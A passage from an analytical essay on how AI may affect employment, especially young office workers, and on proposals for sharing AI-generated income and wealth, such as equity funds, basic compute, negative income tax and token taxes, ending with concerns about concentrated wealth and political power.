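Amodei sounded more hopeful in May 2026. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, people will spend all their time on the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. This is a version of the Jevons paradox, the observation that using something more efficiently can increase demand for it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, thought Amodei was softening his position. By Lichtenberg's account, Amodei hardened it again in June, when he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

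But his January essay uses the same 90% example to describe a stage that ends once machines do nearly everything. His emphasis changed in May more than his argument did. According to Fortune (2026), he warned in the same conversation that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could strain the system enough to cause a "big disruption".

Whether the paradox protects jobs depends on how much more customers would buy. If each worker produces ten times as much, a firm needs all its staff only if it can sell ten times as much. If it can sell only three times as much, it needs 70% fewer people. Demand for legal advice might grow a great deal because many people can't afford a lawyer now, but few companies want ten times as many payroll calculations.

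### Altman, Olah and Huang

On May 26, 2026, Altman told a conference in Sydney that he no longer expected a "jobs apocalypse", but he cited no job figures. He had thought AI would have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) quotes him as "delighted to be wrong". He said his company's technological predictions had been roughly right and its social and economic ones "pretty wrong". He still defended having raised the risk, and said "it still may" happen.

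Altman explained his change of mind by describing an experiment. He had let an AI answer his email and Slack messages, with replies that said "this is Sam's AI", and found that people cared about dealing with a person. He went back to answering some himself. Commonwealth Bank's *We try to think out loud* (2026), the host's account of the interview, includes another explanation, that economic adoption of AI is "still very early".

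It matters which explanation is right, because many jobs are safe for a long time if people insist on dealing with people, whereas job losses are only delayed if companies just haven't got around to using AI. The experiment is a poor guide to the jobs in question, since people who write to Altman want to hear from him, and hardly anyone minds which clerk processes an invoice. The experiment also came from the head of a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public.

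A day earlier, at the Vatican presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah had warned of "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale" (*Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, 2026). He gave no date or probability. His main concern was that if this happens, the world has no way of sharing AI's gains with people outside the handful of rich countries that develop it.

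The two speeches differ in tone but don't contradict each other, and "it still may" and "a real possibility" are close to the same claim. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* nevertheless presented the speeches as a clash.

The same article shows why company announcements are weak evidence either way. Meta, which had planned to invest at least $125 billion in AI that year, had just laid off nearly 8,000 people. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, told Axios that layoffs can help pay for AI and that AI has become a convenient explanation for any cut. Layoffs made to fund AI don't necessarily mean that AI can do the work of the people who lost their jobs. Job openings for software engineers on the website Indeed had risen 18% in a year, even though coding is among the things AI does best, while openings overall on the site had fallen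 4.3%.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees with Amodei more completely than Altman does. In Paris in June 2025, he said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and argued that companies tend to hire more people when they become more productive. He often cites radiology, where software has become very good at reading scans, yet the number of radiologists has grown because reading scans is only one part of diagnosing and treating patients. The example is a good reason not to assume that automating a task eliminates the job. But a radiologist has a medical license and legal responsibility for the diagnosis, while a junior analyst usually has neither, so the example may not apply well to the jobs that Amodei is worried about.

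### Anthropic's own economist

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay on X in July 2026 to explain why AI hadn't raised unemployment. The US rate was 4.2% in June, which the Federal Reserve regards as full employment, and there was about one job opening for every unemployed person. Yet the use of AI was growing rapidly. The AI Daily Brief's *Why AI Hasn't Increased Unemployment, According to Anthropic* (2026) cites his figure that 20% of firms were using it in at least one part of their business.

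A national average could hide rising unemployment in particular occupations, so McCrory also compared workers by how many of their tasks people use Claude to automate. Unemployment hadn't risen any faster among workers with many such tasks than among those with few. He was updating *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, March 2026), which introduced a measure called "observed exposure". The measure combines what language models could do in theory with what people use them for, and gives more weight to uses that automate the work.

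McCrory thinks AI has so far mostly made skilled workers more productive. Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in O*NET, the US Labor Department's list of the tasks that make up each occupation. He calls models "stubbornly jagged", so people still have to direct complex work and catch mistakes. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026) also quotes him as saying that people who know more about a subject succeed more often with Claude, and that people who have used it for six months have more successful conversations than newcomers. He argues that we wouldn't expect experience to matter if the AI were good enough on its own.

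This is good evidence that AI isn't yet putting large numbers of experienced office workers out of work. It is much weaker evidence about graduates, because US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. Someone who has never worked as a financial analyst can't count as an unemployed one, however many analyst jobs have vanished. McCrory acknowledges that hiring of young people in exposed jobs has weakened. In March, Massenkoff and McCrory estimated a 14% relative decline in the rate at which young people started such jobs, but the estimate was barely statistically significant and the decline could have other explanations.

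The O*NET finding is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a firm can manage with fewer paralegals before AI can do everything a paralegal does. If AI does 80% of the work that ten paralegals did, the firm needs only two of them unless it finds more cases.

Lichtenberg goes a little too far in concluding that McCrory's data undermine the size and timing of Amodei's forecast. Amodei agreed in January that AI probably wasn't displacing workers yet, and his range runs until May 2030. The forecast is harder to reconcile with McCrory's own prediction. McCrory doesn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment by July 2027. If he's right, the rate would then have to rise from around 4% to 10% in less than three years for Amodei's forecast to come true. It rose about that fast after 2007, but the cause was the worst financial crisis since the 1930s.

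McCrory doesn't rule out a much bigger change later. He accepts that standard economic models allow for something like a singularity if AI starts to automate innovation, though tasks that are hard to automate could hold it back.

### Young workers in the payroll records

The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, who use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample includes the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They sort occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and track employment in each group by age.

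The study found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in its sample grew about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

The youngest workers, aged 22 to 25, did worse. Their employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs therefore ended 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, which is the study's headline figure. This doesn't mean that 19% of young office workers lost their jobs. Total employment in this age group fell only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline.

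The gap comes from less hiring. After 2022, young workers in jobs exposed to AI became less likely to leave or lose them, and the drop was at least as large as for young workers elsewhere. This matches the pattern Axios described in 2025, in which companies stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use Claude mainly to do the work for them, while employment was flat or rising where people use it mainly to help them work.

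Pay barely changed, which fits poorly with the prediction by Imas and colleagues that AI will affect wages before employment, and with the Apollo study, which found slower wage growth and no effect on jobs. The results may differ partly because the payroll figures cover only base salary, not bonuses, commissions or overtime. Among people who stayed at the same firm, base pay grew more slowly in exposed occupations, but the difference was small compared with the difference in employment.

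Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they haven't shown that AI caused the gap, and some of their own checks give good reasons for doubt:

- Education explains a large part of it. Young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points behind those in the least exposed fifth, but only 9 points once the researchers accounted for how many workers in each occupation have degrees. In another version of the sample, the gap shrank from 19 points to 6 and was no longer statistically significant.
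- Exposed occupations were already on an unusual path. They gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones early in the pandemic and have since lost about 30, so a good part of the fall only reversed a boom.
- A large Census Bureau survey shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 2 points, which could easily be chance, compared with 13 points in the payroll records.

The education result is hard to interpret. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at replacing what people learn at university, and in that case accounting for education removes some of the effect the researchers want to measure. The disagreement with the Census survey is mainly about education, health care and public administration, so it matters less for office jobs. In professional services, information and finance,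 the two sources give almost the same gap, 23 points and 21.

Another explanation is that the economy was weak. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* gives this explanation for 2025 and reports a better job market for the latest graduates. A weak economy should also hurt young people in jobs that AI can't do, though, and employment in those jobs grew. A weak economy could still hurt graduates more if they depend more on new hiring, since many jobs exposed to AI hire people only after university. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree, and it persisted when they left out technology companies or accounted for interest rates and remote work.

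The decline in hiring also shows up outside the ADP records. Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. The pattern is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one payroll company's data, though something other than AI that hit both countries could also have caused it.

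I think AI is probably responsible for some of the gap, but we can't tell how much from the data. Even if AI caused all of it, the gap would be well short of Amodei's forecast. Applied to the whole country, it would mean at most about 2 million missing jobs for young people, and many of the people who would have held those jobs are working elsewhere. The gap grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030, so the decline would have to speed up to reach the half he forecasts. Altman and Huang can't use the healthy national totals to show that entry-level jobs are fine, because young workers are too small a group to affect those totals much.

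### Whether the losses would last

This evidence can't settle whether AI will cause lasting unemployment, because that depends on what people do after office jobs become harder to get. According to Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards doesn't expect a permanently idle class, but she thinks the balance between jobs destroyed and jobs created is deeply uncertain. Molly Kinder, who led a project on AI and work at the Brookings Institution, predicts a "messy middle", a long and difficult period between today's mostly intact labor market and whatever follows. Amodei thinks AI will eventually be able to do everything, so he regards slow adoption and most of his own proposed remedies as ways to buy time.

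How many office jobs AI takes depends largely on whether experience continues to protect workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can get from textbooks and makes the knowledge they pick up on the job more valuable, which would explain why older workers in the same occupations have done well. Firms that stop hiring juniors may therefore run short of experienced staff in ten years and have to start training people again. If Amodei is right about the pace of progress, however, AI will be doing the senior work by then, and firms won't need to resume training.

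Workers in their late twenties are a group to watch. In the most exposed occupations, employment of people aged 26 to 30 has fallen behind by about 5 to 7 percentage points, depending on the sample, and only the larger estimate is statistically significant. This could mean that AI is starting to affect people with some experience. It could also mean that people who weren't hired a few years ago have moved into this age group, since someone who failed to get an office job at 23 in 2023 is now 26. AI will have delayed their careers if they get good jobs a few years late, but the damage will be lasting if the gap continues into their thirties, even if the unemployment rate never reaches 10%.

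## How income and ownership would be shared

Most households live on wages, and governments get much of their revenue by taxing those wages. If AI takes over much of the work, households and governments could both lose income while the economy grows. The leaders have proposed paying people a regular income, giving them part-ownership of the companies and computers that do the work, or both.

### Why the labor share matters

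The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, such as shares, land and machines. In the US, employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of all income in the economy. That income is a little over $30 trillion a year, so each percentage point is worth roughly $1,900 for each of the 163 million people with jobs. A fall in the share wouldn't by itself show that AI was replacing workers, because profits can rise for many other reasons and the measure leaves out what self-employed people earn.

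A lower labor share also reduces government revenue, because the US taxes wages more heavily than income from capital, as Anthropic (2026) points out in its economic policy framework. The table shows an imaginary economy in which workers pay 25% tax and owners of capital pay 15%.

| | Before AI | Workers' share falls, no growth | Workers' share falls, economy doubles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total income | 100 | 100 | 200 |
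| Wages | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Income from capital | 50 | 80 | 160 |
| Tax revenue | 20 | 17 | 34 |

Without growth, wages fall by 30 and the government has less money to help workers. If the economy doubles, wages fall by 10 but government revenue rises by 14, which is enough to replace all the lost wages. This is true even though revenue falls as a share of income, from 20% to 17%. The leaders' proposals are therefore much easier to pay for if the growth they predict comes at the same time as the job losses.

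Governments could also raise taxes on capital, but some of these taxes discourage investment more than others. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish the normal return on an investment, the minimum that makes it worthwhile to the investor, from economic rents, which are any returns above that. Suppose a company would build a data center for a 7% return but earns 30%. A tax on the extra 23 percentage points wouldn't change its decision to build, while a tax on the first 7 might. Governments should therefore tax rents where they can, though it is often hard to tell how much of a profit is rent.

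### Altman's American Equity Fund

Altman set out the first detailed plan in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Each year, companies above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in cash. Both would go into an American Equity Fund, which would distribute them to every adult.

Altman put the value of US companies at about $50 trillion and private land at about $30 trillion, and assumed that both would roughly double in ten years. With 250 million adults, the sum works out like this:

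| | Companies | Land | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
| Value ten years later | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
| Yearly levy at 2.5% | $2.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $4 trillion |
| Payment per adult | $10,000 | $6,000 | $16,000 |
| Payment if the levy cuts values by 15% | $8,500 | $5,100 | $13,600 |

Altman's own figure is about $13,500 a year. It is lower than $16,000 because he assumes the levy would reduce the value of companies and land by 15%. The remaining $100 of the difference is due to rounding.

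A 15% fall in asset prices looks too small. Suppose an asset worth $100 pays $5 a year and investors want a 5% yearly return. After a levy of 2.5% of the asset's value, they would get that return only if its price fell by a third, to about $67. Each adult would then receive about $10,700. The calculation also counts every company, although small ones wouldn't pay the levy.

Only the land levy would bring in cash, so well over half of each payment would be in shares. Anyone who needed the money for rent would have to sell their shares, probably to someone richer. The plan would therefore spread ownership only among people who could afford to keep them.

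The levy on land does better than the levy on companies by Korinek and Lockwood's test, because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it. The levy on companies takes 2.5% of a company's value whether it earns enormous rents or barely a normal return. If a company's shares are worth 20 times its annual profit, the levy equals half of that profit. The company could pay in new shares instead of cash, but its existing shareholders would then own less of it every year.

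### From cash to computing power

Altman has since lost some of his enthusiasm for plain cash. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) quotes him telling the podcaster Theo Von that he used to be "really excited" about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. He now wants people to own a share of what AI creates, so that what they own grows with it. In May 2026 he told The Atlantic that fixed cash payments alone wouldn't be enough and that he favored universal basic compute or public wealth funds, according to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026).

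Universal basic compute would give each person a share of AI computing capacity to use, sell or give away. A designer could use hers to run a team of AI agents, while a retired bus driver could sell his to a company. Most people would probably sell their share, which would give them a basic income that goes up and down with the price of computing.

The size of that income depends on how the government defines the share. If everyone gets a fixed amount of computing and its price falls by 90%, the share loses 90% of its value. If everyone gets a fixed percentage of total capacity, and capacity grows tenfold as the price falls, the share is worth as much as before.

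The government could buy the computing capacity with tax money or require data center owners to give some up, which would be a tax in computing time. Either way, the computers would stay in the companies' buildings and run the companies' models, so the companies could cut people off from the capacity they were entitled to.

### OpenAI's public wealth fund

In April 2026, OpenAI turned Altman's preference for ownership into a proposal to lawmakers. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) recommends a public wealth fund that would hold shares and other assets and pay returns to every citizen, including people who have never owned a share. The fund would invest in both AI developers and firms that use AI. Brave New Coin, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that AI companies would provide part of the starting money. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For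 The Intelligence Age*, the reasoning is that if machines create most of the wealth, it will go to whoever owns the machines, so more people need to own them.

A fund like this would need $6.25 trillion to pay 250 million adults $1,000 a year each, assuming it paid out 4% of its value annually, a rate cautious enough to preserve its capital. If AI companies put in $100 billion a year and the fund reinvested everything at a 5% return, it would take about 29 years to reach that size. People who lose their jobs around 2030 would get very little from it, unless the government borrowed to buy shares or took them from companies, as in Altman's 2021 plan.

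OpenAI's document also suggests shifting taxes away from wages and payrolls and towards corporate income, capital gains and automated labor. Fortune (2026) reports that the document would encourage firms to retrain workers and to try a four-day week without a pay cut. The four-day week would help only people who still have jobs, but Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports that the document also proposes a safety net that could respond quickly to job losses.

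Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wants to abolish federal income tax for Americans earning less than $100,000. This would leave workers with more of their pay, but it wouldn't help people with no earnings, because they have no income tax to save. Lichtenberg (2026) discusses the idea alongside Altman's proposals in *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*.

OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". It offered research grants of up to $100,000, plus up to $1 million in credits for its models, and had received more than 400 responses by June. None of this commits the company to pay into a fund.

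### Musk's federal checks

Musk promises the most, describing a future of universal high income in which everyone can have nearly any good or service they want. He would pay this income through checks from the federal government, which he calls "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI" in a post quoted by Rajan. Musk expects work to become optional in 10 to 20 years, perhaps closer to 10, and says there will be no poverty and so no need to save.

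Paying every US adult $100,000 a year would cost $25 trillion, about four-fifths of what the country now produces annually. If the economy grew 20% a year for ten years, the same payments would take only about 13% of output. With ordinary growth of 2%, they would still take about two-thirds. A universal high income would therefore be affordable only if AI produced extraordinary growth.

His advice about saving is dangerous for the same reason. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that people with few savings when AGI arrives could have no way to support themselves if their jobs disappear. They would then depend on Congress to send the checks on time, whereas someone who saves and turns out not to need the money has lost little.

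### Anthropic's plans for different amounts of job loss

Anthropic starts from uncertainty about how many jobs AI will take. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) collected nine groups of ideas from economists and policy experts and sorted them by how severe the disruption might be:

- For nearly any outcome, it lists grants for training workers, tax breaks for employers who retrain staff, closing corporate tax loopholes, and faster permits for data centers and power lines.
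- For moderate job losses, it lists help for people whose work AI has replaced and taxes on computing or on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies count when they bill customers.
- For fast and severe losses, it lists national funds that own stakes in AI, a value-added tax on consumption, and new taxes on business wealth.

Anthropic doesn't necessarily endorse all of these proposals, and some are far too small for the job losses Amodei has warned about. The proposed program for displaced workers, for example, would start at about $700 million a year. If unemployment rose from 4% to 10%, about 10 million more Americans would be out of work, and that starting budget would provide less than $70 a year for each of them. The program's designers, Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning, would let it grow with the number of displaced workers.

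The framework Anthropic published in June 2026 is more of a plan. It bases how much the government should do on the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main measures |
| --- | --- |
| About 5% | Investment accounts for more people, top-up pay for those who have to take a worse-paid job, training, tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, and monthly payments to people who have used theirs up or can't find a first job |
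| Above any past peak | Long-term income support for much of the workforce, paid for by new taxes |

The federal government has begun to open investment accounts for children at birth. Anthropic would extend them to working-age adults, starting with young people and workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, and let the accounts hold shares in AI companies. It wants to start early so that the money has time to grow. But $1,000 growing at 7% a year becomes only about $3,400 after 18 years, and Anthropic accepts that the accounts can't make up for a permanent job loss that happens soon.

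In the worst case, Anthropic would have unemployment benefits gradually stop depending on a person's old salary, until all recipients got the same basic payment. The company argues that paying people according to their former wages becomes harder to justify once they have been out of work for years. It would also phase out some of the earlier measures at that point, because they tie people's income to having a job. It lists basic income, wealth funds and worker ownership as possibilities but says it isn't ready to recommend any.

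The unemployment rate is a poor trigger for help with the kind of harm seen so far, because it misses most of the young people whom firms never hired. Anthropic recognizes the general problem and wants governments to also watch wages, labor force participation and labor's share of income, but it doesn't say what levels should trigger help.

Amodei (2026) goes a little further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay he published with the framework. He worries that the economy could get stuck with extremely fast growth and extreme inequality. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, he thinks a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. This support could take the form of a basic income, and higher capital gains taxes or taxes on "relevant companies" could pay for it. He would accept some economic inefficiency to slow job losses, because he expects gains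 from AI to make up for it.

In the US, people generally owe capital gains tax only when they sell an asset. Even if the tax were higher, a founder whose shares rise by $50 billion would owe nothing on the increase until selling, and could live on loans against the shares instead. To collect much from the people who gain most, the government would have to tax gains before a sale or take a share of the companies.

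Anthropic has promised some of its own money for research and fellowships, but not for incomes. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company announcement with the same title as Amodei's essay, commits $200 million to trials and evaluations of public policies and $150 million to a fellowship program for people early in their careers.

### DeepMind and the negative income tax

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, assesses eleven policies by four criteria: how much agency they give people, how well they protect people's welfare, whether they would work in different economic scenarios, and whether a government could put them into practice. A policy can do well on one criterion and badly on another. For instance, pay top-ups for people who move to a worse job are fairly easy to run, but they stop working when there are no jobs to move to.

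A Google DeepMind research paper, also titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses an automated evaluation with multiple agents to judge 24 labor, welfare and tax policies in scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy that no longer needs human labor. It recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by industrial policy for particular sectors.

A negative income tax pays people whose income falls below a set level, and the payment shrinks as they earn more. It suits an uncertain future because total spending rises as AI takes more jobs, without a new law. If AI takes few jobs, few people qualify and the program stays cheap.

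Scores from automated agents are weaker evidence for this conclusion than a trial would be. The agents can apply the same criteria to 24 policies quickly and consistently, but their scores depend on their existing knowledge of economics and on how the researchers defined success. The scores can't show how real people would respond to the payments or whether voters would keep supporting them.

### One household under three systems

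Take a couple in which one partner is a paralegal earning $50,000 and the other is a care worker earning $40,000. Three systems might support them if AI takes their jobs:

- A basic income pays each adult $12,000 a year.
- A negative income tax guarantees the couple $24,000 and reduces the payment by 50 cents for every dollar they earn.
- A public wealth fund worth $10 trillion pays out 4% a year, which comes to $1,600 for each adult.

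The table shows the couple's total income before taxes.

| | Both work | Only the care worker has a job | Neither works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earnings alone | $90,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| With a basic income | $114,000 | $64,000 | $24,000 |
| With a negative income tax | $90,000 | $44,000 | $24,000 |
| With a fund dividend | $93,200 | $43,200 | $3,200 |

None of these systems comes close to replacing the paralegal's salary. When the paralegal loses the job, the basic income and the dividend stay the same, and the negative income tax pays only $4,000. These systems can keep people out of the deepest poverty, but a middle-class family would still struggle to pay its mortgage. Unemployment insurance would help such a family more at first because it is based on the previous wage. That is a good reason for Anthropic to favor expanding it before turning to a basic income.

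The basic income looks much more generous to the couple when they both work, but they would also pay higher taxes to fund it. With a 50% tax on all earnings, the couple with one job would keep $20,000 of the care worker's wages and receive $24,000 in basic income, for a total of $44,000. They would have the same total under the negative income tax.

In practice, a basic income arrives every month regardless of what people earn, while a negative income tax requires the government to know their income. If the government relied on annual tax returns, a paralegal who lost her job in January might wait more than a year for help.

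### What people did with $1,000 a month

Altman helped fund one of the largest American tests of unconditional cash. OpenResearch, a nonprofit he helped start, recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 from low- and modest-income households in Texas and Illinois. It chose 1,000 at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years, from late 2020 to late 2023. The other 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison.

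Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues published their first estimates in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024). People who received $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labor force. Their own income, not counting the payments, was about $1,500 a year lower. Their partners also worked fewer hours. Household income from other sources fell by at least 21 cents for every dollar of cash. People mostly used the extra time for leisure. They didn't find better jobs, and they showed no clear increase in education, except perhaps among the youngest.

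*Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), by Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, found no lasting improvement in physical or mental health. People were less stressed and had more secure access to food in the first year, but these improvements faded.

The trial is good evidence that people would not stop working altogether if they received $12,000 a year. It is also evidence that cash alone would not lead them to retrain or find better work. It can't show how people would cope if AI had taken their jobs, because the recipients could still find work and knew that the payments would end. If there were too few jobs, it would also matter less that some people chose to work fewer hours.

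Other experiments share some of these limits. More than 250 guaranteed-income pilots have run in the US over the past decade, according to *Right on Time* (2026), a report by the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income. A pilot that pays a small part of a city's population can't show what would happen to rents, wages and taxes if everyone received the money.

### Whether a rich country could afford it

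A basic income of $12,000 a year for 250 million adults would cost $3 trillion a year, more than half of what the federal government now collects. The net cost would be smaller because many households would pay much of their basic income back in tax. But Altman's equity fund, which would pay each adult slightly more, would need large taxes even after companies and land had doubled in value.

In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, Bruenig (2026) argues that countries can expand the welfare systems they already have and don't need to invent a new one. Most Americans don't have a job at any given time, because they are children, retired, studying, ill or caring for someone. Rich countries already support such people with pensions, benefits, free schooling and health care, and technology that raises output makes it easier to pay for more of this support.

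This argument is a strong reply to the claim that a society can't function unless most people work, but it is less convincing about how to fund the benefits. Today's benefits depend heavily on taxes from people who work, so expanding them to tens of millions of unemployed adults would still require new taxes on capital or consumption. Bruenig's approach does have the advantage of using programs the government already knows how to run, whereas distributing shares or computing time would require a new system.

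### Whether the payments would last

People who live on a government payment depend on whoever controls the government. The US greatly expanded its benefits during the COVID pandemic, and the share of people without health insurance fell to a record low of 7.7% in 2023. Congress let nearly all of the expansion lapse, even though most recipients liked it. Bagenstos (2026) argues in *COVID and the Great Retrenchment* that universal benefits are less secure than many people assume, especially when they are new. Employers have a reason to oppose them, because workers who can manage without a job can demand better pay and conditions. Opponents also successfully presented the pandemic benefits as charity for the deserving poor, which made it easier to say that the benefits had gone too far.

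If AI did most of the work, employers would have less reason to worry that benefits make workers demanding. But they would still dislike the taxes that fund those benefits, and workers could no longer threaten to strike. Trammell and Ho describe the fear that political support for sharing income might disappear once elites no longer need workers. On this view, democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed people who were healthy, educated and willing to work.

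They also give a good reason to doubt this. Developed countries already pay for people whose labor has little market value, including many who are old or disabled, and it isn't inevitable that they will stop. But the comparison is imperfect. Taxpayers support pensions partly because they have aging parents and expect to grow old themselves. The owners of AI companies would have less reason to expect to need a basic income someday.

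Trammell and Ho compare the proposals by how much control they give people over the capital that produces the income. With a basic income, citizens can only vote for politicians who promise to tax it. With a wealth fund, the state is also a shareholder and can vote on how companies behave. With personal investment accounts, citizens own the shares and receive the dividends directly. In the extreme case, the government could give each person some valuable equipment with a switch to shut it down, so they could interrupt production as workers do in a strike. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the risks would be immense, since the equipment might include power stations or other critical infrastructure.

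If people own shares personally, they might sell them too cheaply, especially if they have debts, and millions of small shareholders would find it hard to act together. A government could forbid sales, but then people couldn't sell their shares in an emergency. A public fund avoids both problems, but citizens have to trust the politicians who run it. Combining these systems may be safer than relying on any one of them, because a government that wanted to cut people off would have to both stop their payments and take their property.

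### When the profits are in another country

The United States could fund a basic income by taxing its AI companies, but most countries don't have a leading AI company to tax. Suppose a Portuguese insurer replaces 200 office workers with an AI service from California. Portugal loses the income tax on their salaries and has to pay unemployment benefits, while most of the profit from the service goes to the United States. Companies can also shift profits to tax havens, which is easier when the profits come from software and patents than from factories.

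Anthropic's 2025 collection describes a proposal by tax expert David Gamage to tax multinationals according to where their customers are. A company that makes 3% of its sales in Portugal would owe Portuguese tax on 3% of its worldwide profit, wherever it books that profit. This would work best if many countries agreed to it. The United States would have good reason to resist, because it would lose tax revenue from its own companies.

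A country could act alone more easily by taxing the use of AI. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on model use that governments would collect at the point of sale. In the example, Portugal could add it to every AI bill the insurer pays. But much of the cost might fall on the insurer, which might pass it on to Portuguese customers. The insurer could also avoid the tax by running a freely downloadable model on its own computers, since there would be no sale to tax. A token tax would also make AI more expensive where it helps doctors and teachers without replacing anyone.

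Owning shares avoids some of this, because a shareholder receives dividends wherever the company moves. Norway already invests its oil wealth in companies around the world, and a Portuguese fund could buy shares in American AI firms. But a poor country has little money to buy shares, and they will be expensive if investors already expect AI to be very profitable. Only 52% of the world's population has any form of social protection, according to Anthropic, so many of the people who might lose work to foreign AI would have no safety net.

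## Who would hold wealth and power

Most plans for sharing income would leave control where it is. The owners of an AI company could pay half its profits into a public fund and still decide what its models do and who may use them. Money is only one of three things that could end up in very few hands after AGI:

- Wealth means shares, data centers, land and other property.
- Political power is the ability to make rules and force people to follow them.
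- Control over AI is the ability to decide who uses the best models, for what, and with how much computing power.

It's possible to have wealth, political power or control over AI without having the others. A pension fund may own billions of dollars' worth of Google shares and have no influence over Google's models. A government can control AI by licensing it, without owning any shares. But each of the three makes the others easier to get. Rich people buy influence through donations, lobbying and newspapers. Governments can use their political power to take over data centers. Control over AI brings in profits, and it could bring political power directly if AI systems did the work of police and soldiers.

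### Amodei on trillion-dollar fortunes

Amodei expects AI to create personal fortunes "well into the trillions". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he compares today's fortunes with that of the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, which was worth about 2% of US GDP. The same share today would be a little over $600 billion, and the richest people already have more than that, according to a summary of the essay by Longport, an investment site. Amodei points out that they passed this level before AI had much effect on the economy.

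Comparing these fortunes with GDP makes them sound larger than they are, because GDP covers a single year and a fortune can build up over decades. A fortune of $3 trillion would be about a tenth of current US GDP but less than 2% of everything American households own. It would still be enough to distort politics. With a 4% return, its owner could spend $120 billion a year without reducing the fortune, while all the candidates and campaign groups in the 2024 federal elections spent a total of roughly $16 billion.

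Amodei's deeper worry is that democracy relies on the economy needing the whole population. Trammell and Ho describe a similar fear about welfare payments, that support for them might disappear once elites no longer need workers, but Amodei's worry is about the vote itself. Some historical evidence supports it, since governments that live on oil money have often been autocratic. Norway, the usual counterexample, was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Strong institutions may therefore survive the loss of workers' bargaining power, provided they exist before it happens.

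Amodei includes himself among the people who have too much power. In February 2026 he told an Indian podcaster that power in the AI industry had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). He also said it was somewhat random who ends up leading these companies.

### Who might seize power

The loss of workers' leverage would be gradual, but Amodei also thinks someone could take power suddenly. Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei describes a fully automated drone army that would obey unlawful orders. He also describes a surveillance system that could infer the most private details of every citizen's life from widely available information, which lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote current civil liberties law. The Decoder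 reports that his main concern about military AI is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

In January he ranked the actors he worries about, starting with the most dangerous:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, because China is the most capable authoritarian country in AI and already watches its citizens closely.
2. Democracies that lead in AI, because their governments could turn the same tools on their own people.
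3. Other undemocratic countries with large data centers, because their governments could seize them.
4. AI companies.

He admitted that the last item was "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to write, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's CEO just warned everyone that the next big AI risk*. AI companies have data centers, models, expertise and daily contact with huge numbers of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy, army and police.

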